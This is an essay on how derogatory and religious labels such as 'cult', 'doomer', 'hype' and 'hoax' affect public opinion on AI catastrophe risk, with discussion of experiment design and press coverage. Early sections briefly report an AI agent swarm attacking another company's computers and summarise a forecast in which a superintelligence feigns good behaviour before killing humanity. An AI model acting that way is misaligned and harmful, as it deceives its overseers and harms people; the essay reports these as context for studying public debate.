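# Effects of religious and derogatory framings on public views of AI risk

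## Warnings about AI and the names used to dismiss them

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. It is separate from other worries about AI, such as lost jobs, biased software and faked videos. Some of the people who worry about AI risk run the companies that build the technology. Opponents have often called those who worry about it cultists, doomers, hype merchants and, lately, hoaxers. A label is a short name like these that also judges the person or claim it names. One can study how labels affect the opinions of the public, officials and experts without first settling whether the warnings are right.

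### The risk and the measures in dispute

Warnings about AI are mostly about control. Companies are trying to build machines that outthink people, and those who warn against this say nobody has a reliable way to make such a machine's aims match human interests. Researchers call this the alignment problem. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report on people who want to "hit the brakes" and who say that machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, has made alignment harder. One of them, Nate Soares, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

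The best-known account of how an AI catastrophe might unfold is "AI 2027", a forecast the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligent system behaves well for years, curing most diseases and ending poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people have become an obstacle. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write it, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical, quotes those odds under the heading "Really? Really?" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

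The warnings also come from inside the industry. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk) were all asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet".

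Safety measures are rules or commitments meant to reduce AI risk, and they range from mild to drastic. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* summarises Amodei's requests that month as an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits and international guardrails. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had asked for a six-month pause in training the strongest systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, thought the letter too weak and wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. President Trump, by contrast, argues that constraints would hand the lead to China, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. This range of proposals makes much of the name-calling more effective, because an opponent can respond to a request for audits as if it were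 a request for airstrikes.

### The labels

In everyday speech, a cult is a tight group with strange beliefs and more devotion than is good for its members, usually centred on a leader. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the word to AI risk in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He places the people who warn about AI in a tradition of Californian cults that includes the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, two groups whose members died in mass suicides.

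Rapture and apocalypse are more exact comparisons. In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is the moment when Christ lifts the faithful off the earth before the final troubles, while an apocalypse is the end of the world. People who use these words about AI mean that someone has retold an old religious story with a computer in place of God. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in the spring of 2023 that "AI doomism is quickly becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion." The remark appears in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a polemic by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Whether the comparison is a good one is disputed.

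Merriam-Webster defines a doomer as "an extreme pessimist", often one who thinks that nothing can be done. The entry includes an example from *Ars Technica* in January 2025, which mentions that critics had applied the word to prominent backers of a California AI bill. The dictionary's definition fits them poorly, because people who campaign for a bill evidently think that something can be done. The word's meaning remains in dispute, and Weiss-Blatt defined it much more harshly, with a checklist on which a doomer invents scenarios without evidence, has consumed too much science fiction and wants money from frightened people.

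Hype is exaggeration meant to sell something. Critics who call a warning about AI "hype" are claiming that frightening talk about a product advertises its power. Weiss-Blatt made this charge against Altman in 2023, under the heading "AI Panic Marketing", and asked what could appeal more to investors "than a machine that can become superintelligence".

Calling a warning a hoax is a stronger accusation than calling it hype, because it implies that the people giving the warning know it is false. On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He had already called climate change and the Russia investigation hoaxes, as Basu (2026) pointed out in *I am the Hoax Buster*, so his followers knew that the word meant they should dismiss the warning.

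The last label, effective altruism, is the name of a real movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. It took off in the 2010s with causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and parts of it later turned to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was its most famous supporter until his conviction for fraud. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in the same week of September 2026. When used as an insult, the name works by association. *Time* reporters found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

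Some of these labels contradict each other. Calling a group a cult implies that its members believe their own warnings, while calling those warnings a hoax implies that they don't. Andreessen deals with this by dividing the people who warn about AI into two groups, modeled on the supporters of alcohol prohibition. The "Baptists" are true believers ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), while the "Bootleggers" are executives who expect regulation to shut out their competitors. He then blurs the distinction by adding that some Baptists are also Bootleggers, because they are paid as safety researchers.

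Because of this contradiction, the natural defence against one label can reinforce another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote in a farewell note that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." That is a fair reply to the charge of hype, but it doesn't help against the charge of cultism, because earnest belief is the main evidence for that charge. The software engineer Ian Duncan quotes the note at the top of his essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), which has chapters with titles like "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles".

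### Where "doomer" and "rapture of the nerds" came from

"Doomer" is an old word for a judge or for someone who foretells bad fates. Robert Greene used it in the second sense in a late sixteenth-century play. The modern meaning developed on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon start an irreversible decline. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of words, traces it to a post of 23 February 2005 in which a user sorted the forum's best writers into optimists, moderates and doomers, who thought it was "all over for the human race". The tone was joking, and some people cheerfully called themselves doomers, as in a thread from that August titled "Being a happy doomer".

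Others on the forum disliked the word "doomer" from the start. In March 2005 one user objected to another calling himself a doomer, arguing that anyone who wrote a book and hundreds of posts plainly did not think all effort futile. The word fits poorly in the case of the California bill for the same reason. By September a contributor to Urban Dictionary, a site where users write the definitions, had accused doomers of holding "a faith based belief". Critics had therefore attached the taunt about religion to the word long before it became common in arguments about AI. The resemblance to "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer", probably helped the word spread later.

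The origin of "rapture of the nerds" is unknown. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* credits a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), who speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". The phrase mocks the singularity, a hypothetical moment when technology, especially machine intelligence, starts to advance too fast for anyone to predict. MacLeod may not have coined it, though. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online conversation with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, but could not remember where.

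The joke clearly mocked people who looked forward to the singularity and hoped to upload their minds into computers. The word "cult" was also applied to optimists. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, profiled the Extropians, a group who wanted to live for ever and travel through space and time. The headline called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". So a writer in the 1990s who used religious language about this kind of technology could well have been making fun of optimists.

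### The same words, pointed in several directions

That older use continued. Three days after Trump's post, Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attacked "the billionaire believers in the cult of AI", meaning the people who build it. In her account, they expect a godlike machine to solve all of humanity's problems and are ready to spend any resources to get it. Her cult overlaps with Andreessen's. Maréchal draws on a list of seven related movements, compiled by the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, that includes effective altruism, and Andreessen names Bankman-Fried as a donor to the cult of AI risk. Musk is harder still to place, because he is Maréchal's chief example of a believer but was also among the executives asking for oversight that same month, and Weiss-Blatt lists him as by far the biggest donor to the institute behind the 2023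 pause letter.

"Hype" can also be used against either side. Maréchal applies it to the companies' promise that they are close to a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, while Weiss-Blatt calls the same companies' talk of danger marketing. Many AI ethics researchers more or less hold both views. They favour regulation, but as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes them, they have often dismissed human-level AI as science fiction or a scam that distracts from present harms. Such critics can call both the promise and the warning hype because they think both overstate what the machines can do.

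"Cult" and "hype" can be used against either the people who warn about AI or the people who build it, but "doomer" can only be used against those who warn, since it means a pessimist. Anyone who counts "cult" and "hype" in newspapers or speeches has to check who each use targets, because a rise in the count could mean more scorn for either group.

### Describing, explaining and dismissing

A label can also do quite different jobs for the same speaker. Take the sentence "The people who warn about AI are a cult."

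As a description, "cult" refers to how a group lives, including whether members revere a leader, cut off those who leave, and hand over their money. An outsider could check this by talking to members and former members, and might well reach different answers for a shared house of young researchers and for the chief executive of Anthropic. Neither answer would help establish how likely a catastrophe is.

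As an explanation, the sentence means that these people believe in the danger because they belong to the group. This causal claim is much harder to establish. It requires showing that members would hold the belief regardless of the arguments, and people who came to the belief with no ties to the group are evidence against it. Andreessen admits that the cult has drawn in "some actual industry experts" and treats this as a sign of its reach, but it could equally be a sign that the arguments persuade people who know the subject.

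Calling a group that warns about AI a cult does not justify ignoring its warning, because a cult can be right about something. A weaker argument, that the group's word should count for less, deserves more respect. Most people cannot check a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, so they have to rely on those who seem honest and competent. If a group would sound the same alarm whatever the evidence, its alarm tells a listener little, and the listener has good reason to ask somebody else. But this is not a reason to think the danger is small.

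Andreessen makes all three moves within a few paragraphs. He writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult", that "this cult is why" some doomers sound so extreme, and that cultists' beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objected, in marginal notes on the essay, that shouting about cults does not answer whether AI will kill us all, though he thinks it will not. His objection seems right about the passage on cults but a little harsh on the essay as a whole, which also makes two substantive arguments that do not depend on the cult label: that a machine is not alive and so has no goals, and that the people who warn about AI have no testable hypothesis.

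A listener may not make these distinctions. Someone who hears a dismissive name for people who warn about AI may come to think a catastrophe is less likely. Or they may keep the same estimate and learn only that respectable people, or the leaders of their own party, do not side with those who warn. It is an open question whether these names change what people believe or only show, and settle, who is on which side.

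## Changing beliefs and sorting audiences: how to tell them apart

Suppose a man reads an article that calls Nate Soares a doomer, then tells a pollster that he opposes new rules for AI companies. The word may have lowered his estimate of the danger, made him trust Soares less, or made him reluctant to side with a doomer in public. It may also have had no effect, because he already opposed the rules. The pollster records the same answer in every case.

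### What a label can change

A label could change at least five things about a person who hears it. The table gives example survey questions for measuring each one.

| What may change | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Belief in the risk | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe, and how bad would it be? |
| Source credibility | How honest is this speaker, and how well do they know the subject? |
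| Support for a measure | Should the government require outside tests of new AI systems? |
| Importance of the issue | Where does AI rank among the issues that decide your vote? |
| Willingness to be seen on one side | Would you share this article, or sign a petition under your own name? |

Belief change means a change in the first row. The clearest case of sorting is when a label makes people less willing to sign the petition but doesn't change their estimate of the danger. Lost credibility also counts as sorting if it has no further effect, because a listener who distrusts a speaker stops listening. But it can easily change beliefs too, since most people have to take warnings about AI on trust. Support for a measure can fall through either sorting or belief change. Importance fits neither category well. Someone can still think that AI might kill everyone but stop caring about it when they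 vote, and it seems a bit strained to call that either a new belief or a new side.

Surveys about AI cover these outcomes unevenly. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of the public opinion questions are about what people know or judge to be true, and far fewer are about what they feel or do. Dreksler and colleagues warn that thoughts do not translate directly into feelings, or feelings into actions, so a researcher can't fill in the bottom row of the table from answers to questions about the top row.

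A message can change how important people consider an issue without changing their position on it, and a question about support alone would not detect that effect. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, showed American adults one of three advertisements: one for gun control, one against it, or an unrelated warning about texting while driving. The advertisement for gun control had little effect on support for stricter gun laws. But among the third of participants who were most willing to watch advertisements, it raised the importance of gun laws by about a third of a place in a ranking of five issues. The margin of error runs from 0.01 to 0.66 places, so the evidence is thin. Labelling AI risk as hype might instead lower the importance of the issue. People who hear that label might still favour outside audits but no longer care whether a candidate promises them.

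### One person, two answers

Whichever outcome a researcher picks, the effect of a label on it has the same definition. Take one person and one warning about AI. Write Y(label) for the answer the person would give after reading the warning with the label attached, and Y(plain) for the answer the same person would give after reading it without. The effect of the label on that person is

Y(label) − Y(plain).

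If a woman would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% after reading about "researchers" and at 7% after reading about "doomers", the effect of the "doomers" label on her estimate is −3 percentage points.

Nobody can observe both of a reader's answers under the same conditions. If a researcher shows her the second version a month after the first, her second answer will also reflect a month of news and her memory of the first. The researcher therefore can't measure the effect on a single person, but can still estimate the average effect, because the average of all the differences equals the average of Y(label) minus the average of Y(plain). The researcher can estimate those two averages from two separate groups of people, provided the groups are alike to begin with.

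Randomly assigning readers to versions makes the groups similar. People who dislike regulation are as likely to land in one group as in the other, and so are people who are anxious, well informed or prone to skimming. This holds even for traits that nobody measured. Small imbalances remain by chance, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be.

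Without the coin, someone who compares people who saw the label with people who didn't gets a sum of two quantities:

observed gap = average effect on those who saw the label + the gap that would have existed anyway.

A difference in views between people who saw a framing and people who didn't combines the framing's effect with any differences that already existed between the two groups. Researchers often try to remove the existing differences by adjusting for age, party or education, but they can't adjust for what they did not record. Sometimes an accident assigns exposure almost at random, for instance when a television signal reaches one valley and misses the next. With either approach, researchers have to assume that nothing else separates the two groups. Only random assignment estimates the average effect without this assumption, because it makes the groups alike on average before exposure.

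### When readers choose the outlet

Suppose a news outlet always calls people who warn about AI "doomers", and 45% of its readers support regulating AI, against 65% of everyone else. The 20-point gap could greatly overstate the word's effect on readers, because it also includes any difference in views that existed before they chose the outlet.

Now suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 of the outlet's readers and 1,000 other people, and randomly assigns each person to read an article with the word "doomer" or the same article with "AI safety researcher" in its place. Whichever version they read, 45% of the outlet's readers and 65% of the others support regulation. The word has no effect in either group, so the full 20-point gap would have existed without it. The outlet's readers disliked regulation before they started reading it, and that may be partly why they chose it.

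Whether this counts as sorting depends on why people read the outlet. If they came for its politics or its football coverage, the word "doomer" did not sort them, and the label did not cause the gap between audiences. If people who worry about AI cancelled their subscriptions because of the mockery, and people who enjoyed it subscribed, then the word did sort the audience, without changing anyone's view of the danger. A survey of current readers cannot distinguish these two cases. That would take records of who joined and who left, and ideally a trial in which different households received different wording.

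Comparing an outlet's readers with the rest of the country can also hide a real change in belief. If the readers were unusually worried about AI at first and the outlet reduced their worry to the national average, the comparison would show no gap.

### When the parties move in opposite directions

The second example is a randomized experiment, but its result can still mislead. Suppose two parties are of equal size, and 60% of people in each think that AI risk is serious. People are randomly assigned to hear, or not hear, a politician call the risk a hoax. Among those who hear him, the share who think it serious falls to 54% in his own party and rises to 66% in the other, where many people take his contempt for a view as a reason to hold it. The effects are −6 and +6 percentage points, so the average effect is zero.

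The overall average suggests that the word has no effect, although it has opened a 12-point gap between parties that used to agree. The −6 is also an average, so it could mean that 6% of the party changed their answer, or that 10% moved one way and 4% the other. The experiment's results don't show which happened.

Calling any widening gap between parties "sorting", as people often do, seems too loose for this question. If the people in the example sincerely report how serious they think the risk is, then both parties have changed their beliefs, even though they moved in opposite directions. It would be sorting if their estimates of the danger had stayed the same while one party became less willing to support audits or sign petitions and the other became more willing. A researcher therefore has to ask both how serious people think the risk is and whether they would support audits or sign petitions.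 A survey with one general item on whether people are "concerned about AI" cannot distinguish belief change from sorting.

Answers to factual questions can shift this way too. A researcher told PsyPost that after Trump won the presidency again, Democrats' survey answers about the economy became much more negative and Republicans' became much more positive. Smaller flips had followed past elections, and observers had suspected that people's perceptions could not really change so conveniently.

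### Answers given out of loyalty

That suspicion has a good deal of support. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (*Annual Review of Political Science*), John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz reviewed the evidence on differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. They concluded that these differences often do not come from sincere, considered disagreement, but that their actual causes are hard to establish.

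People may misreport their beliefs on purpose. A Republican who privately finds AI alarming might tell a pollster that it poses no risk because he sees the question as a chance to show support for his side. This is sorting because his estimate of the risk has not changed.

Another possibility, which political scientists call congenial inference, is harder to classify. Few people have a probability of AI catastrophe already in mind. When a pollster asks for one, they construct it from whatever they can think of, and a reminder of their party affects what they think of. After hearing "hoax", the same man may remember past predictions of doom that failed and forget the resignations and warnings from inside the companies, but he still believes his answer while he gives it.

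Whether this counts as belief change or sorting is disputed. One could argue that the man's belief has changed, because his only belief on the subject is the answer he makes up on the spot, and he would make it up the same way in a voting booth. One could also argue that a belief should last after the reminder is gone, and that an estimate that reverts as soon as he stops thinking about Trump only ever signaled party loyalty. The second view seems closer to what most people mean by changing your mind, but it makes belief change harder to demonstrate, because an experimenter would have to ask again weeks later in a survey that mentions neither the party nor the label.

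Researchers can test answers to questions about economic statistics by paying people for correct ones. This shrinks the gap between the parties, according to the researcher PsyPost interviewed. The change suggests that part of the gap was not firm belief, but it does not show whether the money made people more honest or made them think harder. The researcher thinks nobody really understands why surveys exaggerate partisan bias. According to PsyPost's headline on the flip after Trump's win, insincere answers were "not to blame". It would therefore be a mistake to assume that party loyalists are always pretending.

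Researchers can't yet use the payment test on beliefs about AI catastrophe, because the correct answer isn't known. They could pay for accurate forecasts of something nearer, such as the number of serious AI accidents next year, but that would test a different belief. For now, a poll taken after the "hoax" post of September 2026 can measure the gap between the parties' answers, but not how much of that gap reflects sincere belief.

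### How many people an experiment needs

Even a well-designed experiment may be too small. Suppose a label really does lower the share of people who think AI risk is serious from 60% to 56%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the fall is real, four out of five such experiments would detect it. They also usually work at the 5% level, which means that if the label does nothing, only one experiment in twenty would report an effect by luck. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

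n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44] ÷ (0.60 − 0.56)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary, and the last term is the size of the fall, squared. The result is about 2,400 people in each group, or 4,800 altogether. Because the fall is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

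Finding out whether the label works differently in two parties takes a much larger sample. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the effect in one party is 4 points larger than in the other. The researcher has to estimate each party's effect from half of the sample, then subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the sample doubles the variance of each estimate, and the subtraction doubles it again, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Offsetting this fourfold increase in variance requires four times as many people, or about 9,500 in each group.

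The 16 in Gelman's title comes from a further assumption, that the difference between two groups' effects is usually about half the size of the average effect. If the label lowers concern by 4 points on average and the parties differ by only 2, the required number rises to about 38,000 per group. An experiment with 80% power to find the average effect would then have only 10% power to find the difference. When such an experiment finds a "significant" difference, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. A small experiment is therefore weak evidence about party differences, whether it finds a striking one or none.

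The second example, with effects of −6 and +6, is an exception. The effects differ by 12 points between the parties, and by the same formula about 1,100 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. A researcher who had recruited 2,400 per group to look for an average effect would find none, but would easily find the split by analyzing the parties separately.

### Designs that let people choose

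An ordinary experiment is also weak because it makes people read articles they would otherwise avoid. Outside the laboratory, people who can't stand jokes about doomers or have no interest in AI will skip the article. The average effect includes their responses, although the label would never have reached them.

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed a design for political research that can estimate a message's effect separately for people who would choose to see it and people who would avoid it. The researcher randomly assigns people to three groups. The first has to see the message, the second doesn't see it, and the third chooses whether to see it.

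Gaines and Kuklinski's data on attack advertisements and the 2008 presidential candidates show how the calculation works. The data are reproduced in the documentation for a statistical software package, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*. Democrats who had to watch the advertisement gave John McCain an average warmth rating of 27.1, compared with 30.6 among those who were not shown it. In the group given a choice, 41% watched it, and the average rating for the whole group was about 26.5.

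The group with a choice and the group that saw nothing contain the same mix of people, and those who would avoid the advertisement did not see it in either group. The difference of about −4 points between the groups must therefore come entirely from the 41% who chose to watch, which makes the average effect on them about −10 points. Similarly, the difference between the group that had to watch and the group with a choice comes only from people who would rather not have watched, and the effect on them is about +1 point.

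In the group with a choice, those who watched the advertisement rated McCain 2 points higher than those who did not. That comparison alone would suggest the advertisement helped him a little, but the estimate for the same watchers is that it hurt him. With 233 Democrats in the experiment, all these numbers have very large margins of error (the standard error on the −10 is nearly 10 points), so they illustrate the method but provide very little evidence about attack advertisements.

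de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, extended the design and used a far larger sample of 7,298 Americans. They first asked everybody which of three sources they would rather read: Fox News, which leans right, MSNBC, which leans left, or the Food Network, which covers cooking. After some unrelated questions, chance decided who would get a free choice and who would have to read an assigned article. The Fox and MSNBC articles were about legalising marijuana and were almost identical, except that one opposed it and the other supported it. The Food Network articles were about things like buying meat.

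People who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC differed by 0.16 in their views on marijuana, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Reading an assigned article had a much smaller effect. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved opinion in the conservative direction by 0.04 among people who preferred cooking, 0.035 among people who preferred Fox, and 0.018 among people who preferred MSNBC, though the last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. None of the three groups moved in the opposite direction, unlike the parties in the second invented example. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated that if the Fox and MSNBC readers had swapped articles, the gap between them would have shrunk from 0.16 to about 0.10.

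The experiment measured the effect of one article, so it does not show that about a third of the gap is persuasion and the rest is people choosing media that suit them. Fox readers may have arrived with conservative views partly because they had been reading Fox for ten years, and changing what they read for one afternoon cannot reveal that. Likewise, hearing a label such as "doomer" once may do almost nothing even if hearing it every week for three years does a lot.

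The study also measured willingness to share the article, which followed a different pattern from opinion. People who chose the Fox article and people who chose the MSNBC article differed widely on marijuana but were about equally willing to share what they had read. When the study assigned articles at random, people who preferred MSNBC were less willing to share the Fox article than the MSNBC one, but their opinions on marijuana barely differed by which article they read.

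These estimates depend on people knowing which source they would choose. But 16% to 19% of those given a free choice picked something other than the source they had named a few minutes earlier. If the people who switched differ even slightly in their opinions from those who did not, the effects on opinion are no longer distinguishable from zero. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues cautiously conclude that their findings hold with reasonable errors of this kind but not with large ones.

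Srinivasan raises a different objection, that the result depends on which alternatives people are offered. Half of them might choose the political article over something dull, but only enthusiasts would choose it over something funny. The alternative therefore affects who counts as a "chooser", which can change or even reverse the estimated effect on choosers. Srinivasan's own experiment asked participants for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement, under rules that made an honest answer the most profitable. This gives a graded measure of willingness that doesn't depend on the alternative. However, the procedure is hard to understand, and Srinivasan had to exclude people who twice failed questions about it.

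For studying labels on AI risk, any of these designs would be better than simply comparing audiences. A researcher could let some people choose between a mocking article about doomers, a neutral report of the same warning and a recipe, and randomly assign one of the three to everyone else. If the mocking article changed the views only of people who would never have chosen to read it, the word "doomer" would matter much less in practice than its average effect suggests.

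### Two experiments with labels on AI-written text

Two experiments from 2024 randomly assigned a label telling readers that an AI had written the text, and measured credibility separately from policy views.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British people a news article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum with no conditions. The article looked like a page from the BBC's website. For about half of the readers, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it, next to a small round "AI" icon, but was otherwise the same. The participants came from a panel recruited by drawing addresses at random, so they represent the British public better than the volunteers in most online experiments.

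The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Both effects are small (4% and 3% of the scale's length) but very unlikely to be due to chance. Support for basic income hardly changed. It fell by an estimated 0.022 points on a five-point scale, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about six times in ten (p = 0.616).

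The experiment was large enough to make this null result informative. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way on the change in support, so support is very unlikely to have fallen as much as perceived accuracy did. Readers trusted the article a little less but thought the same of the policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for such a policy reflects settled political commitments, which seeing a cue about the source once can't shift.

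Wang and colleagues also had a random half of the participants read a short, neutral explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it before they read the article. Among these participants, the label reduced perceived accuracy by about 0.16 points less than among the others, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. They tentatively suggest that the label's effect came partly from its novelty. If that is right, a label may do less damage as people get used to it, though it isn't obvious that the same would happen with a word like "doomer".

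Almost any label might fail to move opinion on basic income, because people already know where they stand on welfare. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this possibility with an American experiment on subjects chosen because people have weak opinions about them, such as salaries for college athletes and imports of prescription drugs. The researchers recruited 1,725 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, read a short persuasive message written by AI, and then rated their agreement again. They were randomly assigned to an introduction that attributed the message to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or named no author.

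The messages worked, moving opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the attribution made no clear difference:

| What readers were told | Average change in support | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model wrote it | +9.4 | 63.5 |
| A human policy expert wrote it | +10.7 | 64.8 |
| Nothing | +9.4 | 63.9 |

After Gallegos and colleagues adjusted for people's starting opinions, the AI label reduced persuasion by about 1 point compared with the human label, with a margin of error from −2.9 to +0.8. They had planned the sample to detect a 3-point difference, so they could have missed an effect of 1 or 2 points. About 95% of those who were told that an AI wrote the message either believed it or had not questioned who the author was.

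The American experiment does not show lower credibility, however. Accuracy ratings and willingness to share the message barely differ. Only the British experiment found that a label lowered credibility without changing policy views. Sample size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because a drop in accuracy ratings as large as the British one, about 4 points on a 100-point scale, would have stood out in the American data. The wording of the labels is a more likely reason. British readers learned that the author was ChatGPT, while American readers learned that it was an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", a more flattering description.

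These labels describe how a text came about without insulting anyone, so a reader loses nothing by agreeing with the text. "Cult" and "doomer" describe people, and anyone who agrees with those people risks being called the same name. These insults could therefore do more damage than a note about ChatGPT, especially by making people less willing to take a side publicly. They could also make the audience think less of whoever uses them. The subject matters too, because readers can judge for themselves whether college athletes deserve a salary, but most cannot judge whether a future machine will obey its makers. A loss of trust in the speaker might therefore weaken a warning about AI more than it weakened an article about basic income.

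## How the press uses the labels, and who sees them

Apparently nobody has published a count of how often journalists call the people who warn about AI risk "doomers" or "a cult", though researchers have measured the tone and topics of AI news and the fear in its headlines. The best available evidence comes from studies that counted other things, and from research that counted religious language in the older dispute over climate change.

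### The labels in AI news

For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a 2025 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová searched a database for British newspaper articles about AI as a threat to human existence, published in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The search returned 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Most of these mentioned the threat only in passing. She added articles for close reading until new ones stopped raising new themes, ending with five.

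One of the five articles, an opinion piece in *The Guardian* by the novelist Stephen Marche, rejected the warnings outright. According to Horváthová's summary, Marche attacked AI "doomerism", treated it as a form of advertising, and likened fear of AI to religious belief. His article therefore combined three of the labels. The other four, from the *Daily Mail*, *The Independent*, *The Times* and a Scottish paper, relied on statements by prominent people such as Musk and Altman. All five mentioned people or institutions with links to effective altruism, but none named the movement.

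Horváthová picked the articles for variety, so finding these labels in one in five doesn't mean that a fifth of British coverage used them. She also openly opposes talk about distant AI catastrophes, as her title suggests.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose checklist for spotting a doomer appeared in Techdirt, complains in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that journalists who quote warnings about AI rarely mention effective altruism or the overlapping "rationality" movement, which tries to improve people's reasoning. She gives no count, but if she and Horváthová are right, "effective altruism" was a rare label in general news for some time after ChatGPT appeared.

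Weiss-Blatt uses "doomers" in her own voice, but news reporters seem to attribute the word to others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, includes it three times, attributing it to political groups with money from Meta and OpenAI, to the former White House adviser David Sacks, and to industry insiders such as an OpenAI executive. The article itself calls the same people "AI safety advocates". Two articles are too few to establish a rule, but the difference could matter because readers who are told that an AI company's allies call its critics doomers also learn who benefits from the word.

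### What the larger studies counted

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles published by news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify articles that described effects of AI, summarise each harm in a sentence, and assign it to one of seven kinds of risk. They checked 300 of these harms by hand, and the model's classifications closely matched their own.

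The study compared American outlets by political leaning. One of its seven categories covers failures and limits of AI systems, from chatbots that make mistakes to human extinction. Within that category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning outlets on unreliable products. So in the years before Trump's "hoax" post, right-leaning sites were giving their readers warnings about extinction and loss of control. However, the evidence for this contrast is a handful of examples, and the outlets rated furthest right supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

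Allaham and colleagues found politicised language in other categories, such as complaints about "woke" AI, but none in this one. The articles may still have used the labels. The model summarised harms, and calling someone a doomer is not a harm that an AI system causes, so the summaries would probably have left it out. The researchers could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls.

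An even larger collection has a similar limitation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words into topics by the contexts they appear in. One Twitter topic included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out", and one newspaper topic "doomsday" and "campaign to stop". None of the topics in the published selection centres on "cult" or "doomer". But journalists could use a word hundreds of times in a collection that size without it forming a topic, and the Twitter posts stop in April 2023, before Andreessen published his essay about the AI-risk "cult".

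Long interviews give speakers more time for both insults and arguments. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, since updated), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, up to March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The optimists' most common arguments were about the technology rather than the people giving the warnings. They argued that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future, or that a machine designed by people will lack the drives that evolution gives animals.

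This method would also leave out any insult that didn't support a conclusion, so it can't show how often guests used the labels. Koçak and colleagues use "doomers", in quotation marks, as a name for one side of the debate, so the word may be becoming ordinary shorthand in some academic writing.

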